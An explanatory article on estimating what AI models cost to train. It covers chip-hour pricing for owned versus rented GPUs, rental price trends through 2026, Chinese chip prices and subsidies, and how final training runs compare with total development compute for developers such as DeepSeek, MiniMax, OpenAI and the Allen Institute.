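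Estimates for larger runs can leave out their most important assumption, which is how fast each chip computes. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing to pre-train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing training compute at its earlier rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Transformer wrote that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's estimated 500,000 GPUs for three months. That is about 540 million chip-hours, whereas the formula gives 800 million for H100s at 35% utilisation in BF16. The two agree if the chips reach 52% of their BF16 peak, which would be very good, or 26% of their FP8 peak, which is more plausible. The number of chips and months alone does not show which of these the estimate assumes.

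### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders usually overestimate the computing used to train Claude, according to two of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. In a rare disclosure on 4 December, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include some that advanced the frontier of ability, and many took far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

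With the formula's standard inputs, 10²⁶ operations cost $160 million, so the final runs of most of the year's Claude models probably had a notional rent below that. The rent could be higher, though, because utilisation could be lower than 35%, especially in reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating the model were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for other chips to generate the model's answers. A run with much reinforcement learning can therefore use many more chip-hours than estimated from its number of operations.

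The disclosure narrows the apparent gap between the countries. By the rule of thumb, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 7.8 million H100-hours, which would cost $16 million at $2 an hour. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore took at most about ten times as many operations as V4-Pro's pre-training, and some must have taken far fewer. A like-for-like ratio would be smaller still, because Anthropic's totals include post-training and the estimate for V4-Pro doesn't.

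The commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, revised an outside estimate in response to the news. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in FP8, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. The new guess lowers the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, halves the training tokens per parameter, and replaces FP8 with BF16. The smaller model and smaller amount of data reduce the operations about fourfold. The hardware falls only by half, to about 25,000 H100s' worth, because each operation takes twice as long in BF16, so a cost estimate cut in proportion to the operations would be too low.

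An earlier statement from Anthropic also suggests this. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the reported cost is consistent with a model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

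Anthropic's 2026 disclosure said only that "most" of its models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It gave no figure for any particular model, and Nesov pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could well lie above that threshold. The number comes from AI safety laws in California and New York, which use it to define the models they cover. Anthropic has an interest here because it wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, but that change would bring more of its own models under the rules. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. The disclosure is therefore a good reason to lower estimates for most Claude models, but a weak reason to lower them for OpenAI's or Google's models.

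Anthropic still needs substantial computing. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

### Figures for a single stage

Some of the lowest published costs cover only one stage of training. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1, for example, covers only the reasoning stage, which added about 5% to V3's chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it represents 147,000 H800-hours. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* divides these into 101,000 for R1-Zero (an experimental predecessor), 5,000 for creating training data, and 41,000 for R1 itself.

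MiniMax's $0.53 million for M1's reinforcement learning is the same kind of figure, at a rental price slightly above $2 per chip-hour. It is fair to compare this with the $294,000 for R1, or with the 96,561 chip-hours that turned Olmo 3's base model into a reasoning model, though each developer defined the stage differently.

Developers who build on another company's model produce the same kind of number without intending to mislead. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 chip-hours for a Southeast Asian version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That figure covers further training on 200 billion tokens and teaching the model to follow instructions, but not Meta's training of the original model.

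The $4.6 million attributed to Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. CNBC reported the figure in November 2025, citing an unnamed source. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied in a Reddit question-and-answer session that it was not an official number, and that training costs are hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a large part of them. The formula gives a similar figure for Moonshot's earlier base model, Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.4 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, which would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The reported figure may therefore be the notional rent for pre-training the base model, and may leave out the later training that made K2 Thinking a reasoning model.

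## Putting bought and rented chips on the same hourly price

Multiplying chip-hours by $2 prices every developer's chips as if they were rented. Many developers own their chips, so comparing them with developers that rent requires an hourly cost of ownership.

### The hourly cost of an owned chip

An owner's cost for each hour of use is:

*hourly cost = [purchase price × (yearly depreciation + cost of capital) + yearly operating cost] ÷ (8,760 × occupancy)*

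The purchase price includes the chip's share of the server and network. Yearly depreciation is the fraction of that price the chip loses each year, such as 25% for a chip that lasts four years. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect on the money tied up in the chip. An owner who pays cash bears this cost too, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Operating costs cover electricity, maintenance, staff and the building. *Occupancy* is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip is in use. It differs from FLOP utilisation, since a chip can be in use all day and still reach only 35% of its peak speed.

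DeepSeek has not published what it paid for V3's 2,048 chips, so this illustration keeps the earlier invented price of $40,000 per chip and the four-year life. It also assumes a 10% cost of capital, $1,500 a year in operating costs per chip and 80% occupancy. Each chip then costs $15,500 a year over 7,008 hours of use, or about $2.21 an hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost $6.2 million, compared with $82 million to buy all the chips.

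Depreciation accounts for $3.2 million of the $6.2 million. The cost of capital adds $1.3 million, idle time adds $1.2 million, and operating costs add $0.5 million. An analyst who only divides the purchase price by the chip's lifetime will find about half of the owner's cost.

Published figures can replace some of the invented inputs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes $450,000 for a server with eight H200s (a later version of the H100 with more memory), within a range of $322,500 to $500,000. Adding its estimated network cost brings the total to about $58,600 per chip. The article also assumes that chips are busy 80% of the time in training, but closer to 40% when serving users.

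Epoch AI counts 24% of the servers' price as the yearly cost of depreciation and capital together, well below the illustrative 35%. One reason is a longer server life, since 24% corresponds to a little under six years at a 10% cost of capital. The other is that the simple formula applies the 10% to the full purchase price every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. Equal yearly payments over four years, as on a mortgage, would each be 31.5% of the price, which would lower the illustrative cost from $2.21 to $2.01 an hour.

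Operating costs are easier to build up from their parts. ChinaTalk's eight-chip server and its network switches draw at most 10.6 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At the average load and cooling overhead that Epoch AI assumes, a chip uses about 9,400 kilowatt-hours a year. ChinaTalk puts industrial electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the US, so powering a chip costs about $560 a year in China and $840 in the US. The chip's share of a building costs about $1,100 a year in China and $1,900 in the US, using ChinaTalk's construction costs and Epoch AI's yearly charge of 13% for buildings. The yearly total per chip, before maintenance and staff, is roughly $1,700 in China and $2,750 in the US.

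With the purchase price of $58,600, the 24% yearly charge and $1,700 in operating costs, an hour costs $2.25 and V3's run costs $6.3 million. This is close to the first answer partly by luck, because the higher purchase price offsets the lower yearly charge. The table shows the effect of changing one illustrative input at a time.

| Input | Lower-cost case | V3's run | Higher-cost case | V3's run |
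|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip | $30,000 | $4.8 million | $60,000 | $9.0 million |
| Life of the chip | 6 years | $4.8 million | 3 years | $7.5 million |
| Cost of capital | 6% | $5.5 million | 15% | $7.0 million |
| Yearly operating cost | $1,000 | $6.0 million | $2,750 | $6.7 million |
| Occupancy | 95% | $5.2 million | 50% | $9.9 million |
| All five together | | $2.6 million | | $20.2 million |

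The extreme cases are unlikely because they require every input to be off in the same direction. DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which assumes the chips were rented, is well within the range, so it is a fair approximation of what the run would have cost an owner.

### Why rent should approach the owner's cost

In a competitive market, chip rents should stay close to this hourly cost. A company that charges much more attracts rivals, who buy chips and undercut it. If rents fall below the cost, companies stop buying chips to rent out until rents recover. Whitfill and Wu (2025) rely on this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* when they use rental prices for laboratories that own many of their chips. They also warn that the market is not really competitive, because Nvidia dominates it.

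A high profit margin on Nvidia's chips raises the purchase price, which raises both the owner's cost and the rent, so Nvidia's dominance matters less to this comparison than it may seem. A shortage, however, raises rent relative to the owner's cost, because competitors who cannot get chips cannot offer lower rents. Rent should normally be somewhat above the owner's cost, because the company renting out the chips also bears the risk that a customer leaves.

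### The 2024 method

The study that established this kind of estimate, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculated the cost of the hardware from the value it loses during a run. It assumes that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve. Expressed as a power of ten, its first formula is:

*value at the start of training = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)*

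A chip is thus worth 72% of its price after one year and about half after two. The second formula charges part of this value to the run:

*amortised cost = value at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32*

When only the price of a single chip is known, the method multiplies it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to include the network. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists an H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, so an installed H100 would cost about $50,000 to $71,000. The illustrative $40,000 therefore looks low for a buyer in 2026.

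Energy has a formula of its own:

*energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × average share of that power in use × data-centre overhead × chip-hours*

The method gives a hardware cost of $3.0 million for V3, using $40,000 chips that came onto the market a year before the run. Electricity adds about $250,000 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour or $380,000 at 9 cents, even if the servers draw full power throughout. The result is well below the $6.2 million from the owner's formula because the method leaves out the cost of capital, idle hours between runs, the building and its staff. It also leaves out the value the chips lost before the run began.

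The study estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, but that the final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Dividing the $40 million by the 54 to 60 million A100-hours in the leaked data gives about 70 cents per A100-hour. Since an A100 does about a third as much work per hour as an H100, that is a little over $2 per H100-equivalent hour.

Pricing training runs at cloud rental rates gave costs about twice as high, on average, as amortising the cost of the chips. GPT-4 is a typical case, and the AI Index's $79 million estimate for it used rental prices. The study uses amortised costs as its preferred measure for the largest models, because their developers usually own chips or negotiate private rates. A comparison that uses rental rates for one developer and amortised costs for another can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even if both runs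 used the same amount of computing. The choice of method has less effect on estimated growth, with costs rising 2.4-fold a year by one method and 2.5-fold by the other.

Google's training runs are harder to price because Google does not sell its TPUs. For the TPU v4, the study estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an equivalent GPU, and used a figure between the two, about $5,200. The chip part of Google's cost is more than five times as high using the GPU price as using the manufacturing cost, so an amortised cost for a Google model needs a wider range than one for a model trained on Nvidia's chips.

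### A one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI's later model covers a whole data centre, including the building and other items that the 2024 study left out. A typical US centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Converting the up-front cost into yearly charges and adding the running costs gives a total cost of ownership of $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of this total, and electricity, at an assumed 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, makes up about $0.6 billion, or 7%.

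The total can be converted to a cost per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so one gigawatt supports about 480,000. If the GB200s in Epoch AI's model use similar power, each costs about $2.02 per hour of use if it is never idle, or $2.53 if it is in use 80% of the time.

Renters were paying far more than this by late 2026. The B300, another chip of the same generation, rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The two figures are not fully comparable, since Epoch AI's model describes a very large owner and the index covers smaller providers. Even so, the nearly threefold gap suggests rents for new chips were well above owners' costs. Using the November rent for a company that owns its data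 centres would greatly overstate its costs.

### The dispute over how long chips last

A chip's useful life has to be estimated in advance, and the estimates have become contentious. ChinaTalk calculated costs over three years, but noted that chips can last much longer and that three years is when replacing them may become worthwhile. Large cloud companies use longer periods in their accounts, and SemiAnalysis reports that financial analysts criticised those that chose six years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry went further and accused the companies of fraudulently understating depreciation by extending the assumed lives of their chips, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

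Disagreement over how long computing equipment lasts affects estimates of a data centre's yearly cost, but not the cash spent on chips. In Epoch AI's model, assuming a three-year life raises the data centre's yearly cost from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, and assuming a seven-year life lowers it to about $7 billion.

Rents so far in 2026 support the longer estimates of chips' useful lives. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% above the level implied by steady depreciation over six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running to 2028.

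This weakens Burry's charge but doesn't settle how long chips will last. Old chips rent for high prices during a shortage, and those prices could fall quickly when supply catches up. The evidence does show that a three-year life was too pessimistic for H100s bought in 2023. A sensible comparison of two developers ignores the lives in their accounts and applies the same life to both, using a range from three to six years.

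A shortage also raises the cost of using one's own chips, though accounts don't record the increase. An owner who could rent out an H100 for $2.74 an hour gives up that income by training on it, whatever the chip originally cost. This lost rent matters to a company deciding whether to start a run, but the purchase price is a better basis for working out what a past run cost its owner.

### Who pays for idle hours

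Occupancy has a larger effect than any other input in the table, but outsiders can rarely observe it. Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) notes that idle equipment between training runs raises the effective cost of each run. According to ChinaTalk, some data centres in China have stood idle for lack of good chips and customers. Surplus and shortage can coexist because a customer who needs a large training cluster cannot use scattered servers, as Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication explained in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Zheng also distinguished between chips that an operator has installed, chips allocated to a customer and chips doing productive work. A data centre can report high occupancy based on allocated chips even when few of them are doing productive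 work.

Idle time is easy to count twice. MiniMax's chip-hours for M1 appear to cover every hour it had set the chips aside for that stage, idle or not, so the occupancy term should cover only the time between jobs. A tenant renting a cluster likewise pays for every reserved hour, so multiplying reserved hours by the hourly rent gives the full bill, with no adjustment for idle time.

The cost boundary determines whether a run's cost should include idle hours between jobs. If DeepSeek kept its cluster busy with experiments when it wasn't training V3, little of the cluster's cost was for idle time. If it had bought the cluster only for V3 and then left it unused, V3's cost would include nearly all of the $82 million, less the chips' resale value. Analysts should therefore show the cost at full occupancy and list the idle charge separately.

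### Rental prices since 2024

DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour is hard to check directly, because most published price series for late 2024 mix several chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $1.35 for a group that combines the H100 with cheaper chips such as the A100. The renewals at unchanged rates suggest that H100 contract prices in 2023 and 2024 were close to those of early 2026, around $2. DeepSeek's assumption therefore looks reasonable for its time.

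Rental prices fell in 2025 and then recovered. One-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, as demand for AI agents used up spare capacity. World Journal cites a different index, from Silicon Data, in which the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 in August.

H100 rental prices can differ widely even in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026, providers' transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. List prices at the largest cloud companies are higher still. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud business charged $6.88 for an H100 without a commitment, while the smaller provider Lambda charged $3.99. Another provider, Nebius, raised its list price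 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price | V3's chip-hours at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $4.7 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $6.6 million |
| August 2026 | Nearly $3 | Silicon Data's index (World Journal) | $8.4 million |
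| October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions (EconoTimes) | $7.6 million |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | $9.8 million |
| October 2026 | $6.88 | Amazon's list price, no commitment (IntuitionLabs) | $19.2 million |

SemiAnalysis argues that posted prices are a poor guide because customers rent most capacity under negotiated contracts of six months or more, and posted prices change late. The firm arranges rentals and sells price data, so it has an interest in this claim, but the October figures support the claim. Large AI laboratories usually sign contracts for four or five years. The list price for a single hour is the wrong price to use for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

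The hourly price also depends on the size of the cluster. In November 2026, contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10%, according to SemiAnalysis. Elon Musk replied that the drop applied to blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little, and that large, well-connected blocks were becoming more expensive (IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*). Musk was looking for capacity to rent at the time and gave no prices. Still, the distinction is plausible, and it means an index based on small rentals can understate the cost of a frontier training run.

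Better reference prices are becoming available. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US prices for four of Nvidia's chips, starting with the H100. These prices cover rentals without a commitment and rentals that the provider may interrupt, so they will be more useful for tracking price changes than for pricing a long reservation.

An estimate of what a developer spent on a training run needs an hourly chip price from the time of the run. V3's run ended in 2024, and pricing it at October 2026 rates would add $2 million to the estimate.

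### Chip prices in China

A Chinese developer may pay a different price than a US developer for the same chip. The clearest way to account for this is to calculate each developer's total cost twice. The first calculation applies one price to both developers, so their totals differ only by how much computing they used. The second uses the price each developer paid. Comparing the cost difference in the two calculations shows how much of it comes from prices.

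Rents for older chips are similar in China and the US. Since September 2026, the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) has published an index of Chinese rents that converts several kinds of chip into H100 equivalents. On 20 November the index stood at 16.535 yuan an hour, or about $2.47 (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, 2026), which is 10% below the US transaction price in October. The index price includes value-added tax, which many businesses can reclaim, and covers bare servers without cloud software (SMM, 2026).

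Quotes for particular chips are lower still. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* gives monthly rents per server in September. An eight-chip H100 server cost 87,000 yuan, or about $2.25 per chip-hour, and an H800 server cost 69,000 yuan, or about $1.79. Renting V3's chips in China at the H800 price would have cost $5.0 million, less than DeepSeek's notional rent. This is good evidence that $2 was not an artificially low price for H800s, although SMM notes that demand had been shifting from H800s to faster chips.

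The newest chips cost far more to buy in China than in the US. US export controls bar sales of Nvidia's B300 to China, so Chinese buyers have turned to the grey market. A server with eight B300s cost about $1 million in China in April 2026, against $550,000 in the US, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). By 10 October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan ($2.5 million), according to Caijing's *倒卖B300*. The highest quotes reached $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

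With the other illustrative inputs and no allowance for the network, the owner's formula gives about $3.65 an hour at the US price, $6.50 at the Chinese price in April and $21 at the highest quote in November. The $21 figure should not be used in a developer's costs without evidence that the developer paid the quoted price. Caijing describes a market crowded with middlemen and fraudsters, in which one broker spent two months without completing a sale. Asking prices in such a market may be well above what anyone pays, and servers bought a year earlier were far cheaper.

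Chinese rents support this caution. In April, tenants paid up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server, according to The Standard. That is under $5 per chip-hour, less than the formula gives for a server bought that month. Rents for older chips are also low relative to purchase prices. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* mentions an H100 server on sale for 3.4 million yuan, when the highest monthly rent in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. At that rent, the owner would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, before running costs. SMM warns against judging the market from a single quote, but landlords who charge such rents probably bought their servers when prices were lower.

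Chinese computing looks much more expensive than US computing at purchase prices, but similar at rental prices. An analyst who uses purchase prices for one country's developer and rental prices for the other's can get very different results depending on which method is applied to which developer. The premium for restricted chips should be included only in the second total, and only to the extent that the developer paid it.

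Huawei's chips should be priced in a similar way, after an adjustment for how much computing they do. ChinaTalk puts the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system with 384 chips, at about $8 million, against $2.6 million for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. It estimates that the Huawei system does about 2.1 times as much useful arithmetic in training, so the same work requires about 45% more spending on hardware. The same work also uses about twice as much electricity. The estimate is based only on memory speed and ignores network delays, so the 45% figure is rough. The price for Huawei users should include these extra costs, because producing the same computing does cost more on Huawei's chips.

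### Subsidies, foreign data centres and exchange rates

Cheap Chinese electricity has little effect on the hourly price. For the eight-chip H200 server, paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9 saves about 4 cents per chip-hour, and even free electricity would save a Chinese owner only 8 cents. For a CloudMatrix 384, halving the price of electricity would save about $140,000 a year, while depreciation and capital cost $2.8 million. An electricity subsidy may still persuade a company to use Huawei's less efficient chips, but it cannot explain a model that costs a tenth as much as a rival's.

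Computing vouchers, with which Chinese local governments pay part of a company's computing bill, could matter more because they apply to the whole rent. A voucher covering 30% would lower a $2 price to $1.40. Public support can also reach users through institutions such as universities. SMM found that a university in north-western China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, while the commercial price was 1.92 yuan. SMM attributes the difference to both subsidies and the university's cost structure, and warns against comparing the two prices directly.

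Subsidies should appear on a separate line. A subsidy lowers the developer's cost by the amount received, but the chips, buildings and electricity still cost the country the same, and taxpayers cover part of the bill. The same rule should apply to the US, where Epoch AI assumes that data centres pay no sales tax on their equipment because most states exempt it.

Many Chinese developers avoid the domestic market by renting chips abroad. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia, and MiniMax rents both at home and abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These chips should be priced at the rent where they are located, whatever the tenant's nationality, although Chinese tenants can be charged more. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies,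 and one source said that Moonshot was asked to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

A larger advance payment adds much less to a tenant's cost than an equal increase in rent. If a tenant pays an extra 40% of a one-year contract at the start, it pays that money about six months early on average, which adds about 2% to the cost at a 10% cost of capital. The greater risk is losing access to the chips. In November 2026, the US government announced a forthcoming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to restricted chips, and providers began offering spare capacity to US customers. Rents for the B300 fell by 7%, according to The Business Times, so restricting Chinese tenants can make computing cheaper for everyone else.

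Exchange rates add a smaller error. The yuan reached 6.705 to the dollar in early December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High* (2026). SMM's index price of 16.535 yuan is $2.47 at that rate but $2.30 at 7.2 yuan, roughly the rate when DeepSeek released V3. An analyst should convert costs at the average rate for the period when the developer paid them, and publish that rate with the original yuan amount. Adjusting for the lower cost of living in China makes sense for some salaries, but not for chips that developers buy or rent on an international market.

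## Adding experiments, staff, data and help from other models

An hourly price turns a final run's chip-hours into dollars, but a developer also pays for everything that led up to the run. An analyst can add the missing items one at a time:

*development cost = (final run's cost ÷ its share of development compute) + staff + bought data + fees for other models' output*

The share has the largest effect on the result, and few developers publish enough to calculate it.

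### Final runs as a share of development compute

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs used 9.6% of development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

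When MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed twelve-month spending on development compute of $141 million and $216 million, respectively. OpenAI's total of $5 billion is less certain because it comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. According to the reports, OpenAI's costs included $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall to 8%.

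None of the three companies reports what its final runs cost, so Epoch AI estimated that too. Developers pay for computing some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released between October 2024 and September 2025.

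They then converted each model's arithmetic operations into dollars, using the same formula as for other undisclosed runs. A simulation drew 50,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. Rent ranged mostly from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and utilisation from 15% to 35%, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. (The article gives two different ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%.) Each draw applied the same rent to every model, so too high a rent for one model could not offset too low a rent for another.

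OpenAI's share depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of about $480 million for all the OpenAI models counted. The share is also two years old. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

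MiniMax's higher share comes largely from a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the calculation removes the video models' final runs but leaves their experiments in the total.

Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the cost of equipment that Z.ai owns. Including that equipment would raise its development compute and push the share used for final runs below 12.3%.

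Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. For MiniMax without video, the 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%, nearly a factor of two in each direction. The same factor would put Z.ai's share between about 6% and 24%, so the differences between the companies may not be real. It is much safer to conclude that final runs took well under half of the spending. Final runs probably accounted for a somewhat higher share of the arithmetic, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

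### What Olmo 3's records show

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 provides a check based on recorded chip-hours instead of accounts and press reports. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million H100-hours for the whole family, which has two model sizes, each with a reasoning and an instruction-following version. Final runs took 1.49 million of these hours, while experiments, failed runs and other development work took 6.85 million, or 82.2%. At $2 per chip-hour, the final runs cost $3.0 million and the whole effort cost $16.7 million.

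| Stage of training | All chip-hours | Spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.9% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

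These hours exclude the compute that the team used to generate synthetic data on AMD chips. Counting that compute as slightly under a million H100-hours would lower the final runs' share to about 16%.

In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, development took only about half of the computing. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which a developer has to tune separately. Olmo 3 went through at least six rounds of tuning, whereas a model with only pre-training needs one. The Allen Institute may also run more experiments than a company in a hurry would, because it is a research organisation that publishes its comparisons.

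*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a more recent open model from Switzerland, gives a less exact figure. It lists about 2 million GPU-hours of logged production training, out of 9 million allocated to the project. The logged hours are 22% of the allocation, but they exclude post-training and some stages missing from the logs, so the true share of final runs was higher. The project also started from the finished Apertus models of 2025, whose pre-training used more than four times as much energy as the logged runs.

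### Grossing up V3

These shares are much lower than analysts assumed two years earlier. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* put the total computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, which makes the final run 25% to 83% of the total. Epoch AI's newer shares imply a total of 4 to 10 times the final run. The older range was based on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and general information about Meta's infrastructure, all from before developers added long stages of reinforcement learning. It also covered only work on one model, while a company's total includes research that leads to no model.

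Dividing V3's notional rent of $5.576 million by each share gives the following estimates.

| Source of the share | Final run's share | V3's development compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 assumption | 25% to 83% | $6.7 million to $22 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $25 million |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | $31 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $45 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $58 million |

Based on Epoch AI's shares, V3's development compute cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range reflects only the differences between three central estimates. Using the 90% interval for MiniMax without video would widen it to between $24 million and $87 million.

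DeepSeek could have supplied that much computing. At $2 an hour, $58 million buys 29 million chip-hours, two-thirds of what 5,000 chips provide in a year. Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks imply that DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s at the time, but it may still have had 5,000 or more.

The true figure may be nearer the bottom of the range, because nearly all of V3's reported run was pre-training. Final runs took 31.5% of the hours in Olmo 3's pre-training, the highest share of any stage. At the same share, V3 would have cost $18 million, close to the lower end of Interconnects' guess of $17 million to $28 million.

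### Sharing research between models

A company-wide share is a weak guide to any one model because it averages over large and small models, successes and failures, and sometimes text and video. GPT-4.5 dominates OpenAI's final runs, so the 9.6% is a poor basis for estimating the experiments behind a smaller OpenAI model. The share also depends on which models a company releases, since a company that trains a large model and then shelves it will appear to have spent more on research.

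The problem is worst for cheap final runs that depend on expensive ideas. Dividing the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 by Epoch AI's shares gives $1.3 million to $3.1 million. Nothing links that range to what DeepSeek spent working out how to train a reasoning model.

Research also serves several models. DeepSeek had already used multi-head latent attention, its memory-saving technique, in V2, so only part of the cost of developing it belongs to V3. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on research for two models whose final training runs cost $5 million and $15 million. Splitting the research equally gives development costs of $35 million and $45 million. Splitting it in proportion to the final runs gives $20 million and $60 million. Both methods account for the full $80 million.

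Charging the full $60 million to each model gives $65 million and $75 million. These are reasonable estimates of what each would have cost if the developer had made nothing else, but adding them counts the research twice. Once the first model exists, the second costs only its final run of $15 million plus any new experiments.

Dividing a run's cost by a company-wide share assigns research costs to models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. This is a sensible default for comparing large models from different companies, as long as the analyst applies it to all of them.

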